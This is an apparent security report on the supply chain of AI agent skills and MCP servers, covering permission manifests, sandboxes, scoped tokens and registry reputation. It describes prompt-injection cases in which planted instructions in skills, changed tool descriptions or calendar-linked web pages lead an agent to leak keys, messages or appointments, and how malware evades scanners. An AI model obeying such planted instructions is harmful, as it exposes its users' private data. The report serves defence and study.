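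SkillsMP collects every public skill file on GitHub, so the sample probably includes many that people wrote for themselves and never meant to distribute, and a version field would matter less for those. Jia and colleagues recommend that developers who reuse other skills keep a record like a lockfile, listing the source repository and exact version of each. They also cite complaints from Claude Code users that installing a skill copies its files but loses the record of where they came from. An installer could keep that record by saving the repository, commit and hash with the copy.

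Skills that rely on other components need more than a hash of their own folder. Jia and colleagues wrote a program to find such dependencies in each skill's text and code, and its results closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample of 500. It found that 36.6% of the skills depended on a package, another skill or an online service, but only 1.4% had a field for declaring this. One skill, `windows-95-web-designer`, listed no packages but relied on three other skills whose dependencies brought in 1,754 packages. Of the skills that depended on axios, 98% did so only through other dependencies. A user who pinned one of these skills but not its dependencies would have had no protection when attackers hijacked axios.

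Jia and colleagues also found copies of `clawhub1`, a skill that researchers had already reported as malicious, in a GitHub collection where other skills could depend on it. Removing a skill from one registry doesn't remove copies elsewhere. A list of hashes of known malware would catch exact copies, but changing a single character would avoid a match.

### Packaged servers and verified names

A local MCP server distributed as an npm or PyPI package can have a pinned version, a hash, provenance and an independent rebuild. A user still has to match the server's name to the right publisher, and the official MCP Registry checks part of this.

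A publisher must log in to a GitHub account to publish under a name that starts with `io.github.` and that account's name. To use a name based on a web domain, such as `com.example`, the publisher must show control of the domain. The registry also checks that the listed package contains the matching server name, so that a publisher can't list somebody else's package as its own.

Under these rules, the developer of `postmark-mcp` couldn't have published it under Postmark's domain name. The developer could still have listed it under a personal GitHub account with "postmark" in the second half of the name, which might have fooled a user who ignored the first half. The rules also don't protect users if somebody steals the account or domain, and they don't cover what the code does.

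### Descriptions that change after approval

With a remote MCP server, the user's software receives only a list of functions and their descriptions, so the user has no program to hash or rebuild. In a 2025 demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs, a test server first offered a harmless function. After the user approved it, the server changed the function's description to instruct the agent to misuse a separate WhatsApp server and leak the user's messages.

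The agent's software can prevent this by hashing each function's name, description and inputs when the user approves them, and asking for approval again if any of these change. Invariant Labs built a scanner that does this. But legitimate servers also update their descriptions, and people who see frequent approval requests may stop reading the requests. Showing only the changed words would make them quicker to check.

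Approval also has to apply to the content, not just a name. Check Point, another security firm, found in 2025 that the code editor Cursor identified the MCP servers a user had approved by their names. An attacker who could edit a shared project could replace the command behind an approved name, and Cursor would run the new one without asking. Cursor now asks again after any change.

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed in *ETDI* (2025) that publishers sign and version the definitions of their functions. The agent's software would check the signature and ask the user to approve a function again if its definition or permissions changed. Unlike a hash alone, a signature would show that an update came from the same publisher, and it would make it harder for an impostor to offer a function under someone else's name. But the publisher could sign a malicious definition, and the user would have to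 notice it when approving the change.

Hashing or signing a description does not show what the server does with the data it receives. If `postmark-mcp` had been a remote server, its developer could have added the line that copied every email without changing the description. Jia and colleagues found that 22.25% of skills depended on an outside service, so this problem extends beyond MCP servers.

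Web pages that a skill tells the agent to read pose a similar problem, as with AIR's test skill and `money-radar`. A skill's author can avoid this by copying the text into the skill's folder, where the hash covers it. That isn't practical for information that has to stay current, such as prices, so the user has to trust whoever controls the page each time the agent reads it.

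## What can a permission manifest prevent?

A user who can't judge the people behind a tool can still limit what the tool can do. A permission manifest comes with a tool and lists the resources and actions its author says it needs, such as reading the calendar or connecting to one website. If the computer blocks everything else, a dishonest author can do less damage, and so can an attacker who hijacks an honest author's account. The manifest doesn't show that the author is honest, though, because an attacker can copy one from an honest tool.

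### Displayed, checked or enforced

Suppose a skill called `meeting-brief` prepares notes for the user's next meeting. Its manifest lists one permission, reading the calendar. One of its scripts also opens the file containing the user's private key for logging in to remote servers and sends a copy to the skill's author.

If the installer displays the manifest without enforcing it, a user can approve "Read your calendar" and the plugin can still steal the key. Displaying the manifest may be worse than showing nothing, because the user is reassured by a claim the thief wrote. A signature on the manifest would show who made that claim, but the claim would still be false.

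If the registry checks the manifest against the code, a scanner can detect that the script opens a key file and makes a network connection, neither of which the manifest lists. The registry can then reject the skill. But the author can hide the mismatch, for example by having the script download the malicious code when it runs, as `better-polymarket` did.

If the computer enforces the manifest, the script can access only the calendar. It can't open the key file, even if nobody has read the script and even if the code that steals the key is added later.

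Enforcing a manifest blocks only what the manifest doesn't allow. If the author lists "read files" and the user agrees, the script can open the key file. Some thefts need no extra permission. `postmark-mcp`, which secretly copied its users' emails, had to be able to send email to work, and the same permission would cover sending a blind copy.

### What Android's manifest taught

In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) worked out how Google's phone system, Android, enforces its manifest. Each app runs under its own low-privilege user ID and can open only its own files by default. To read the contacts list, an app has to ask a separate system process, which checks whether the app holds the right permission. The check has to happen there because an app can bypass any check inside its own process. The core of the operating system enforces a few permissions directly,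 including internet access.

Felt and colleagues then wrote a program that compared the permissions each app requested with those its code needed. Of 900 apps, 323 (35.8%) requested at least one they didn't seem to need. In a separate check by hand, 17 of 18 apps the program had flagged did request unneeded permissions. Among apps that the program could analyse fully, 56% of those with unneeded permissions had only one, and 94% had four or fewer.

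Many of the unnecessary requests came from developers' confusion about which permissions they needed. Android's documentation listed the permissions needed for 78 functions, while the researchers' tests found 1,259 functions that needed one. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% opened the phone's own Camera app, which already had it. Enforcement also gives developers a reason to ask for too much, since an app breaks if it lacks a permission it needs but still works with extra ones. Android also didn't automatically install updates that asked for new permissions, which encouraged developers to request them early.

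Android held each app to its list of permissions, so users were safe only if they rejected lists that were too broad, and few did. Felt, Ha and colleagues (*Android Permissions*, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install apps. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions. In the observed group, 42% didn't know that the installation page listed any. Only 2.6% of survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow.

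Most people relied on reputation instead. In the laboratory, 22 of the 25 participants considered reviews while choosing an app. Six said they had learned from reviews what a permission meant or why an app wanted it. Felt and colleagues suggested that the one in five participants who noticed and understood permissions could protect everyone else by writing about permissions in reviews. ClawHub has no written reviews, so its most careful users can't warn others this way.

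Android 6.0 changed when users decide whether to grant permissions. *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions* (Lake, 2015) announced that apps written for that version would ask while running. Android's *Runtime permissions* says this applies to permissions it classes as dangerous, and that apps may ask when the user opens a feature that needs one. The user can then judge whether the request fits what they are trying to do.

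In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) recorded the real permission decisions of 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days. Participants denied 16.7% of requests on average. They denied 12.2% of the requests they said afterwards they had expected, and 26.9% of those they hadn't. A prompt for the key file while an agent is summarising a meeting would also be unexpected.

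Users denied 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation, against 15.4% of those without one. An explanation is useful when it is true, but the app's developer writes it, and Cao and colleagues cite earlier research that found many such explanations incorrect. People use narrower options when they have them. On Android 10 phones, two thirds of those who granted location access allowed it only while the app was in use.

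Better timing didn't make permissions much easier to understand. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Bingyu Shen, not the Shen of the PyPI experiments, Wei and colleagues, 2021) found that only 6.1% of users could accurately work out what a group of permissions covered from what the phone told them. Of the five kinds of extra information tested, telling users whether the app could use a permission in the background helped most, and telling them how many other users had granted it helped least. But reputation may affect choices earlier. Bugiel and co-authors interviewed 19 US Android users for a 2026 study and found that trust in other people, and the place where someone discovered an app, shaped permission choices before any prompt appeared.

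### Browser extensions

Browser extensions started out with much more access than phone apps. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010) found that Firefox extensions ran with all the user's privileges, so they could read any of the user's files and start other programs. Of the 25 popular extensions they studied, 88% needed less access.

Chrome extensions must list their permissions in a manifest, and the browser blocks most attempts to use a restricted function that the manifest doesn't cover. Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?*, examined 136,018 extensions collected in December 2019. They found that 59.2% listed at least one permission that their code did not appear to use. For example, 18,991 asked for access to cookies, which can keep people logged in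 to websites, and 12,174 of those never used it. Some of these may be false alarms, because the researchers' program could miss code that an extension hid or loaded later.

Chrome users once had to accept every permission an extension requested or do without it. Google later let them limit an extension to the current site or to when they click it. It also introduced Manifest V3, a stricter set of rules that removed some of the functions malicious extensions relied on. Pantelaios and Kapravelos tested whether such extensions could adapt and found that 290 of those they examined (56%) could still do harm after changes to their code. The stricter rules did stop the other 44%. Developers' habits seem to have changed less. *Analysis of insecure configurations in Chrome Web Store extensions* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) audited 287 extensions and found that many still had excessive permissions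 without a clear reason.

### What exists for agents

Agents have four mechanisms that resemble a manifest or its enforcement, but only two of them can block anything.

| Mechanism | Who sets the limits | Who enforces them | Effect on the theft by `meeting-brief` |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tool annotations | The server's developer | Nobody | None |
| `allowed-tools` in a skill | The skill's author | Nobody | None, or it removes a prompt that could have exposed the theft |
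| Sandbox | The user or the agent's vendor | The system running the agent | Blocks it if the key file is outside the sandbox |
| Scoped login token | The user, by approving what a developer asks for | The online service | None, because no service guards the key file |

An MCP server can attach annotations to each of its functions. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four yes-or-no hints: whether the function only reads, may destroy something, has no further effect when a call is repeated, and deals with the outside world. The defaults are cautious, so the agent's software should treat a function without annotations as one that may destroy data. But the specification requires that software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* rules out basing decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted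 server. Even if a "read-only" hint is truthful, the function can still be used to steal data.

Model Context Protocol's own safeguard is to require the program that hosts the agent to get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool. Whether the program does so depends on its developers.

A skill's optional `allowed-tools` field looks like a manifest, but it mostly loosens restrictions instead of imposing them. Pandey and colleagues explain that it lists functions the agent may use without asking the user, and that in Claude Code the agent can still use all its other functions. If `meeting-brief` lists the file-reading function there, the user may lose the one prompt that would have revealed the theft. The field also can't express access to passwords or environment variables, where programs often keep their access keys.

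Earlier agent tools had stronger limits than skills do. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Each plugin could perform only the operations in its manifest, and its code ran on the provider's servers. But writing one required programming, and the format couldn't express long procedures. Few developers or users adopted plugins, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Anyone can write a skill in ordinary prose, which is partly why skills are popular and also why they are hard to confine.

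A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach. Whether a skill runs in one depends on the agent. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's developer API but with the user's full local rights in Claude Code. Claude Code now also offers file and network isolation. Lakera, an AI security company, found that OpenClaw skills ran without any sandbox. Skills work inside the agent's existing session, so a sandbox around that session gives every loaded skill the same access. Because skills don't have to state what access they need, it is hard to tell whether the sandbox is too loose for a particular one.

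Scoped tokens are the most dependable of the four for online accounts. When a user connects an agent to a calendar service through OAuth, a standard way to grant limited access without sharing a password, the service issues a token with a list of scopes, such as reading events. The service refuses anything outside those scopes, however the agent or the skill behaves. MCP uses OAuth for servers that require a login, and *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes an extension that makes a token valid for only one service.

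### How much access skills have

Even when the online service enforces the scopes, developers can ask for too many. Lakera collected 4,310 OpenClaw skills and examined 221 in depth. It found that 70.1% of the 221 asked for broader OAuth access than they needed, such as full control of a code repository when read access would have been enough. That is about twice the rate that Felt and colleagues found in Android apps. But Lakera doesn't say how it chose the 221, and it sells protection against such problems, so the figure may not hold for ClawHub as a whole. It also found that 43.4% contained patterns that could let someone insert commands through text the skill handles. An attacker who did so would gain any excess access the skill had.

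Pandey and colleagues measured what skills are able to do, whether or not they need to. Of the 6,309 listings they studied, half could run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), about 35% could read files, 31% could write them, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could access passwords or other credentials. A manifest that permits shell commands limits very little, because a command can do almost anything the user's account can. Few skills seem to run shell commands on any given occasion. When the researchers ran the listings in a test environment, they recorded shell commands for 518, about one in twelve.

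Most skills with this access show no sign of malice. Among the listings with the two highest levels of exposure, 1,306 had a benign verdict and 315 a malicious or suspicious one. Removing every malicious skill from the registry would therefore leave most of the highly exposed skills in place, and somebody could still hijack or manipulate them.

Skill authors rarely fill in the `allowed-tools` field. Of the 6,061 listings whose headers the researchers could read, 770 (12.7%) had anything in it. Of those 770, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% listed something it didn't need, and some did both. Only 22% matched. Omissions were much more common on ClawHub (88% of listings that used the field) than on skillsmp (31%). These figures rest on language models' readings of the files.

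Android developers, by contrast, requested too many permissions because an undeclared one would break their app, whereas a skill works just as well with an incomplete list. Enforcing skill authors' lists might therefore make them more complete, but would probably also make them too broad. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a registry or an independent assessor could instead draw up the list from the skill's files, which might also give agents a better basis than praise for choosing skills.

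### When the agent lends its rights

Now suppose the attacker replaces the thieving script in `meeting-brief` with an instruction in `SKILL.md` for the agent to copy the key file into its notes and send them to a web address for formatting. A sandbox for scripts has no script to confine, because the agent opens the file itself, using rights that the user gave it for other work. Pandey and colleagues call this a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 paper by N. Hardy for a program tricked into using its rights on behalf of somebody who lacks them.

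The host has to apply a skill's manifest to the agent's actions as well as to the skill's scripts, but it is hard to know when the manifest applies. The user's request, several skills and any web pages the agent has read all share one context. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillGuard* that models can't reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data in that context. If the agent has read two skills and then opens a file, the host can't tell from the action alone which skill's manifest should cover it.

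Browsers have a milder version of the problem. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues describe how, once a user lets a website see their location, an extension running on that page can get it too without listing the permission. MCP servers have a similar weakness. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites research showing that servers commonly store a login and reuse it for later calls, whoever makes them. A caller without access could then act with another caller's rights.

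### When every action is allowed

Harm can also come from a combination of permissions that are reasonable separately. Suppose a non-malicious version of `meeting-brief` reads the calendar, opens web pages linked in invitations and emails its notes to the user. An attacker sends an invitation with a link to a page containing instructions to email next month's appointments to a stranger. The agent reads the calendar, opens the page and sends the email, and the manifest permits all three actions.

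Security researchers use the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Pandey and colleagues found it in 628 of their 6,309 listings, about a tenth. They saw no data leaking this way, so the figure counts opportunities for theft. They also found 397 listings with access to both credentials and the network. They argue that both groups are small enough to review by hand.

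Reading listings one at a time would still miss risky combinations of installed skills. One skill may read private files and another may post to the web, and each manifest looks harmless alone. The host would have to consider all loaded tools together. For example, it could ask the user before sending any message from a session that has handled both private data and an unfamiliar web page.

### Rights for one skill

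SkillGuard tries to enforce a manifest for each skill, covering both the text the skill adds to the agent's context and the actions that follow. The manifest gives each capability, such as writing files, a rule to allow it, deny it or ask the user. The system checks each action against the current rules and denies anything they don't permit. When asked, the user can approve the action once or for the session, or refuse it. For shell commands, a small agent first reads the command and any script it refers to, and works out which permissions the command needs.

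Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard with three coding agents on SkillInject, a collection of skills containing malicious instructions. SkillGuard reduced the attack success rate from 35.3% to 20.7% when the instructions blended in with the skill's subject, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when they were obvious. Pan and colleagues say the permissions need to be finer, with lists of exactly what each risky permission lets a skill access.

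With SkillGuard, the agents processed 24.7% more text on average, which makes tasks more expensive. They completed ordinary tasks as often as before in Gemini CLI and Claude Code, and slightly less often in Codex CLI. Some tasks under attack finished sooner because SkillGuard stopped the attack early.

AgentBound, which Pan and colleagues discuss, enforces an Android-style manifest for each MCP server but doesn't cover the instructions in skills. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a sandbox that limits a skill to the resources it declares, even if it tries to gain more while running. A stricter design would run each skill in a separate agent session, with only its own files and rights, and pass back the result. The skill's instructions could then no longer use the main agent's rights directly, but they could still influence the main agent through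 the result, which it has to read. The skill would also lose access to the rest of the conversation, which it may need to be useful.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that fine-grained permission control is still uncommon in agents, and warns that users may tire of prompts or grant too much. Android users grew tired of permission requests and also granted too much. In the 2012 laboratory study, ten people knew about the permission list but ignored it, and three of them said they used to read it. An agent that takes hundreds of steps in an afternoon could produce far more prompts than a phone.

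### Rights for one task

A manifest grants permissions for as long as the skill is installed, so even a well-enforced one has to cover everything the skill might ever need. *SkillScope* (2026) proposes judging each action against the user's current request instead. It allows an action only if the request permits it and the task needs it. If the user asked for a summary of their appointments, a skill that can read and delete appointments could then only read them.

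Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse to limit an agent to a specific action. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a scope that lets an agent transfer money but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob. A newer standard can express such limits, but if each call needs its own scope, the user must confirm every step. The holder of an OAuth token also can't narrow the token's permissions before passing it on, as *AIP* (2026) explains, so an agent that delegates a small job to another agent may have to hand over all its access.

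*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares a broad token with tokens made for one task. The researchers listed in advance which actions on which resources each task needed, and the model couldn't add to the list. The service checks every request against this list and tells the agent when it refuses one, so that the agent can try something else. One version ties the token to a secret key, which makes a stolen token useless on its own. This version passed all eight preset tests, which included a stolen token, a replayed request and an action outside the scope.

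Those tests show that a service can enforce a narrow list once someone has written it, but not that software could derive the list from a request such as "get me ready for tomorrow's meeting". A permitted action can also return a new resource that nobody could have listed, such as a link to a shared folder, and the system then has to decide whether the agent may use it.

There may be no single narrowest list of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) uses Google's published rules for 517 of its APIs. Under these rules, when a function accepts several scopes, any one of them is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. For example, a skill that has to read one appointment might be able to use either a scope for reading all the user's calendars or a scope for reading and editing a single calendar. Neither scope contains the other, so the better choice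 depends on whether the user would rather risk a leak or an unwanted change.

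## How can a registry make reputation harder to fake?

A registry can make it harder for a bad tool to look good before anyone installs it, while permission limits reduce the harm it can do afterward. The registry has this influence because it decides who may publish, what to count, how to rank search results and what to show agents. Most of these choices burden honest publishers in some way, and attackers can get around each of them with enough effort.

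### Names that cost money or effort

Fake accounts and whitewashing both depend on new names being easy to get, and Douceur's results suggest that only an authority that checks people can make them scarce. Registries check very little. ClawHub requires a login, unlike skills.sh, but in early 2026 it accepted any publisher with a GitHub account, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. It has also required the account to be at least a week old, but an attacker can create fifty accounts at once and wait a week.

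Requiring publishers to prove that they control a web domain is a stronger check, and the official MCP Registry already does this for names based on a domain. Without it, a stranger can claim a prefix that users associate with a well-known organisation. Underhill (2026) reported this practice on ClawHub in June in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub's staff can reserve, transfer or rename a disputed name after reviewing evidence, but by then users may have installed the impostor's tool. A domain check happens before the listing appears. It costs a company almost nothing, but a hobbyist may not own a domain, and an attacker can buy a lookalike such as `npmjs.help`.

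Checking a company's legal identity makes a false name much harder to use. But it doesn't help when an attacker takes over a real publisher, as happened with the hijacked Nx Console release.

A registry could also ask publishers for a deposit and keep the money if a tool turns out to be malicious. In the earlier model, a penalty *L* deters a publisher only if somebody can find the person behind the account. A deposit is a penalty the registry can collect without finding that person, because it already holds the money. The right amount is hard to set. A $100 deposit would do little to deter the ClawHavoc attackers, whose rented malware cost more than that, but it would put off many people who want to give away one free skill.

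A single deposit per account is also too little for a publisher with many listings. Unit 42 found one account that had put the same malicious payload in most of its skills. Requiring a deposit for each listing would fix this, but honest publishers with large collections would pay more. Because scanners raise so many false alarms, a person would have to confirm the malware before the registry kept a deposit.

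### Counting installs that last

ClawHub now also keeps an install count, which is harder to fake than the download count that O'Reilly and Silverfort inflated. According to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, the install count goes up only when a logged-in user installs a skill with the command-line program, and only once per user. O'Reilly would have needed 4,000 accounts to add 4,000 false installs.

ClawHub's install count doesn't go down when people uninstall a skill. Its rule was stricter earlier in 2026. An older version of OpenClaw's *Telemetry* describes a `clawhub sync` command that reported every skill in the user's folders. This let ClawHub see when a skill had disappeared, and it stopped counting installs in any folder that hadn't reported for 120 days. To keep a skill looking popular, an attacker would have had to keep thousands of fake accounts reporting.

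The older count may have missed most users because it depended on people running the command. It also required ClawHub to store a scrambled identifier for each folder and the last part of its path. The new system collects no information about local folders. As a compromise, the program could report once a month that a skill is still installed, without giving its location.

Under either rule, honest publishers get no credit for users who aren't logged in or have turned reporting off. The count also relies on a message from the user's computer, so someone with enough accounts could send false reports without installing anything. ClawHub's older numbers are still in use. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists downloads and stars among the "trust signals" to check before installing.

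### Discounting accounts that act together

Attackers still seem to buy stars. In November 2026, the security firm AIR described TrojanPony, a campaign that copied popular skills and added password-stealing malware. Five of its repositories had a total of 2,482 stars, and AIR suspects that count was inflated, according to IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026).

A registry could give less weight to accounts that behave alike. By a standard statistical formula, *n* votes with an average correlation *r* are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent votes. If 50 accounts from one merchant star the same tools in the same week and their *r* is 0.9, their stars are worth about 1.1 independent votes. Stars from 50 strangers with an *r* of 0.02 are worth about 25.

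The registry would have to estimate *r* from each account's history, much as StarScout did on GitHub. Colleagues or classmates who install the same tools on the same day would look like a ring and lose some influence. Attackers could give each account a different history, but this would raise the price of every star.

How the registry responds to a suspicious pattern also matters. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* forbids inflating installs, downloads or stars, and opening new accounts to get round a ban. It says that a statistical signal doesn't prove abuse. ClawHub checks publishers daily and automatically warns those that cross its highest threshold. If a publisher still crosses it at the next eligible scan after the warning deadline, ClawHub may act against the account without further review.

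The warning protects honest publishers from a mistaken ban, but it is less useful against thieves, who may need only a few days. Automatic bans would also let a publisher buy fake stars for a competitor to get it banned. A registry can avoid this by immediately removing suspicious stars from the count and the ranking, and banning the publisher only if there is other evidence.

### A history for each version and owner

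A count attached to a name carries over even after changes that should make users reconsider. `event-stream` kept its download count when a stranger took it over, and the copied Paperclip skills kept theirs when the attackers added malware. A registry could instead record each install with the exact files and the owner at the time. On 12 July, a user looking at a Paperclip copy would then have seen many installs for the old files and hardly any for the new ones.

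When a project changes hands, the registry should reset its counts to zero but keep warnings and records of removed versions. Otherwise, an owner could get rid of a bad record by transferring the project to a second account. Resetting the counts would disadvantage companies that reorganise and honest maintainers who take over abandoned projects. The registry could reduce this disadvantage by showing the old total separately, labelled as the previous owner's. It should also show the total for earlier versions beside the count for the newest one. Otherwise, every bug fix would make a tool look untested, and publishers might delay releasing fixes.

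A seller can avoid the reputation reset by handing over the account's password instead of transferring the project, and stealing an account doesn't trigger the reset either. A registry could treat a new recovery email address, or a release without the project's usual provenance, as a possible change of owner.

These measures are easier for a registry that stores the files itself. skills.sh instead fetches them from GitHub, which permanently retires a renamed project's old address only if the project had passed a certain number of downloads. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that marketplaces distribute skills themselves, keep snapshots that nobody can change, and retire abandoned names.

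### What the agent sees

A registry could give agents a short record with fixed fields for the tool's functions and limits, the access it needs, its verified publisher, and the date of the current version. ClawHub already has most of this information. Since June 2026, every skill has had a Skill Card listing who published it, what it can do, what the scan found, and where it came from. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub checks these details instead of copying the publisher's description. An agent can read the card with a command, but putting the same fields in the search results would also reach agents that don't run it.

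Fixed fields would also leave no room for praise, which strongly influenced the models in Wang's experiments. However, honest publishers couldn't explain a feature that doesn't fit a field. Dishonest ones could switch to false specifications, since the same models also favoured tools with an extra checkable fact. A registry would therefore have to test the claims or mark them as unchecked. It would also have to keep sales text out of its search index, because wording can move a skill up the rankings before the agent sees any results.

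Randomising the order would remove the large advantage of first place, but the registry should shuffle only tools that match the request about equally well. Shuffling also rewards anyone who floods the registry. Suppose ten honest publishers each offer one email skill, and an attacker uploads 40 near-identical copies of another. An agent picking at random would choose the attacker's skill 80% of the time. If the registry showed only one skill from each group of copies, that would fall to about 9%. The attacker could use a language model to make the copies look different, so the registry would also have to limit each publisher to one result, which works only if it is hard to register many publisher names.

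Hiding popularity from agents would stop them from following false counts and one another. On ClawHub, it would also hide some real information, because higher download counts there were weak evidence that a skill was safe. The registry could still use the counts privately and inspect the most downloaded skills first, so faking downloads would lead to an earlier inspection without attracting more users.

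### Measuring usefulness directly

Without popularity as a signal, agents need another way to choose between tools that offer the same thing. *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes SkillTester, which gives the same model the same tasks with and without a skill. It scores each task and averages the scores to measure the skill's usefulness.

| With the skill | Without the skill | Score |
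|---|---|---|
| Agent never uses the skill | Either result | 0 |
| Agent fails | Either result | 0 |
| Agent succeeds | Agent fails | 100 |
| Agent succeeds | Agent succeeds | At least 20, and 50 if both runs cost the same |

Cost here means time and the amount of text the model processes. Suppose a skill has ten tasks. It makes two possible, fails one and goes unused in one, and the agent does equally well without it in the other six. The skill gets 100 points for each task it makes possible, 50 for each of those six, and 0 for the other two, so its score is (2 × 100 + 6 × 50) / 10 = 50.

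Buying stars doesn't change a skill's SkillTester score, and SkillTester treats badges and popularity as claims to check. A developer can raise the score by writing a skill that helps, or by finding out the tasks in advance and tuning the skill to them. Each task runs only once per test, so luck can affect the result. Scores will also go out of date as models learn to do more without help.

A useful skill can still steal, as `better-polymarket` did, so SkillTester scores security separately. It tests for unsafe actions, access beyond the skill's role and mishandling of sensitive data. It then averages the pass rates for the three groups. A perfect average earns "Pass", 80 or more earns "Caution", and anything lower is "Risky". A skill that passed every test in two groups but failed half of those on sensitive data would average 83 and get "Caution", even if it had leaked passwords. Showing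 the three scores separately would reveal the low score on sensitive data.

Albrecht and Reitmann (2026), in *DCI*, warn that a single score can hide weaknesses. Their index for open-source packages combines nine factors, such as security, code quality and documentation, with weights from a survey of ten developers. On 92 popular PyPI packages, its correlation with OpenSSF Scorecard, an established set of automated security checks, was 0.396, so the two scores share only about 16% of their variation. Part of that correlation exists because the index uses Scorecard data. The test covered only popular packages, so it can't show whether the index separates malware from legitimate code.

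### Scanner verdicts are reputation too

Users rely on scan results, like star counts, as somebody else's judgement of files they haven't read, though a scan may look more objective. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub at the end of May. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines and website-reputation services. ClawHub's static analysis looks for dangerous patterns in code and text. NVIDIA's SkillSpector also uses a language model to assess a skill's instructions and access.

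SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and static analysis 6.6%. The table compares the overlap between the scanners with the overlap expected by chance.

| Pair of scanners | Skills both flagged | Expected by chance | Overlap as a share of all skills either flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | About 2,550 | 9.4% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | About 2,160 | 10.4% |
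| Static analysis and VirusTotal | 586 | About 340 | 6.5% |

Only 468 skills (0.69%) were flagged by all three scanners. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, conclude that the scanners detect different risks. ClawHub has a language model weigh the three results and give a final verdict. It judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of these. SkillSpector had flagged only 6.8%, far below its rate for the registry as a whole, so the skills it flagged were less likely than others to be judged malicious.

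That comparison has two weaknesses. The study counted missing and failed scans as unflagged, so SkillSpector may not have finished scanning some of the 206. The judge had also seen VirusTotal's results, so VirusTotal's high share may partly result from the judge relying on them. Koc and colleagues describe the verdicts as automated labels and plan to have people check some of them.

The same judge rated 25,504 skills, 38% of ClawHub, "suspicious". Users who avoided all of them would have far fewer skills to choose from, and honest publishers would lose users. Holzbauer and colleagues showed that checking flagged skills against the GitHub projects around them can remove many false alarms. Two people independently checked 18 of the flagged projects and judged them all benign. The automated check cost about one cent per skill, so a registry could afford to run it regularly.

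A single label can mislead even when the reasoning behind it is sound. Socket's *vercel-automation* (2026), an audit of a skill on skills.sh, has the result "Fail" and an alert labelled "Malware", but in the explanation Socket reports no obvious signs of malware. Socket was concerned that the skill used an outside service to reach the user's account. An agent that read only the label would reject the skill for the wrong reason.

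Scanners can raise many false alarms, which take work to check. In a small company's test, described in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran SkillSpector, without its language model, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. Of the 276 serious alarms it raised, 269 were false. Some came from skills that quoted malicious instructions to warn the agent against them. SkillSpector also blocked nine of ten malicious skills that the company had written as a test, so it was useful to someone prepared to read the alarms.

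Malware can also pass security checks. On 26 November, one of the TrojanPony skills was still on skills.sh with passes from three independent audits, and nobody had submitted its malicious files to VirusTotal. The test skill that AIR promoted in June had also passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). Attackers generally keep the harmful part outside the files that the scanner reads, or add it after the scan.

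A clean scan result becomes less reliable over time because the skill or a web page it depends on may change, and the scanners change too. ClawHub's audit page now combines its own risk analysis with SkillSpector and a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, so a pass in November doesn't mean the same as one in June. A registry should show the date, version and scanner beside each result, as Socket does with the date and version, and scan again whenever the files change. ClawHub also separates its audit status from a risk level that describes how much access the skill has, so a powerful but legitimate skill needn't look like malware.

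### Open registries and curated catalogues

A curated catalogue lists only tools that somebody has reviewed. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI put every ChatGPT plugin through automated and human checks before listing it, while the main skill marketplaces have no mandatory security review. ClawHub now checks skills before publishing them, but a language model gives the verdict.

Having people review every skill would be expensive. ClawHub had more than 67,000 skills by the end of May, and OpenClaw reported scanning thousands of new publications a day. If there were 2,000 a day and each took 15 minutes to review, the registry would need more than 60 full-time reviewers. New publishers would also have to wait, and reviewers under pressure might favour publishers they know.

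Reviewers also make mistakes, as the collection owner who accepted AIR's test skill did. Everything in a curated catalogue benefits from the catalogue's reputation, so one bad approval can do more damage there than on a site that users already distrust.

An open registry could instead review by hand only the skills with the "lethal trifecta", about a tenth of the listings that Pandey and colleagues studied. If the same share held for ClawHub in May, about 6,700 skills would need review. At 15 minutes each, one person could review them in roughly a year, or a team of ten in about five weeks. Updates would add to the work, and attackers would try to make their skills look less risky than they are.

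### What registries changed in 2026

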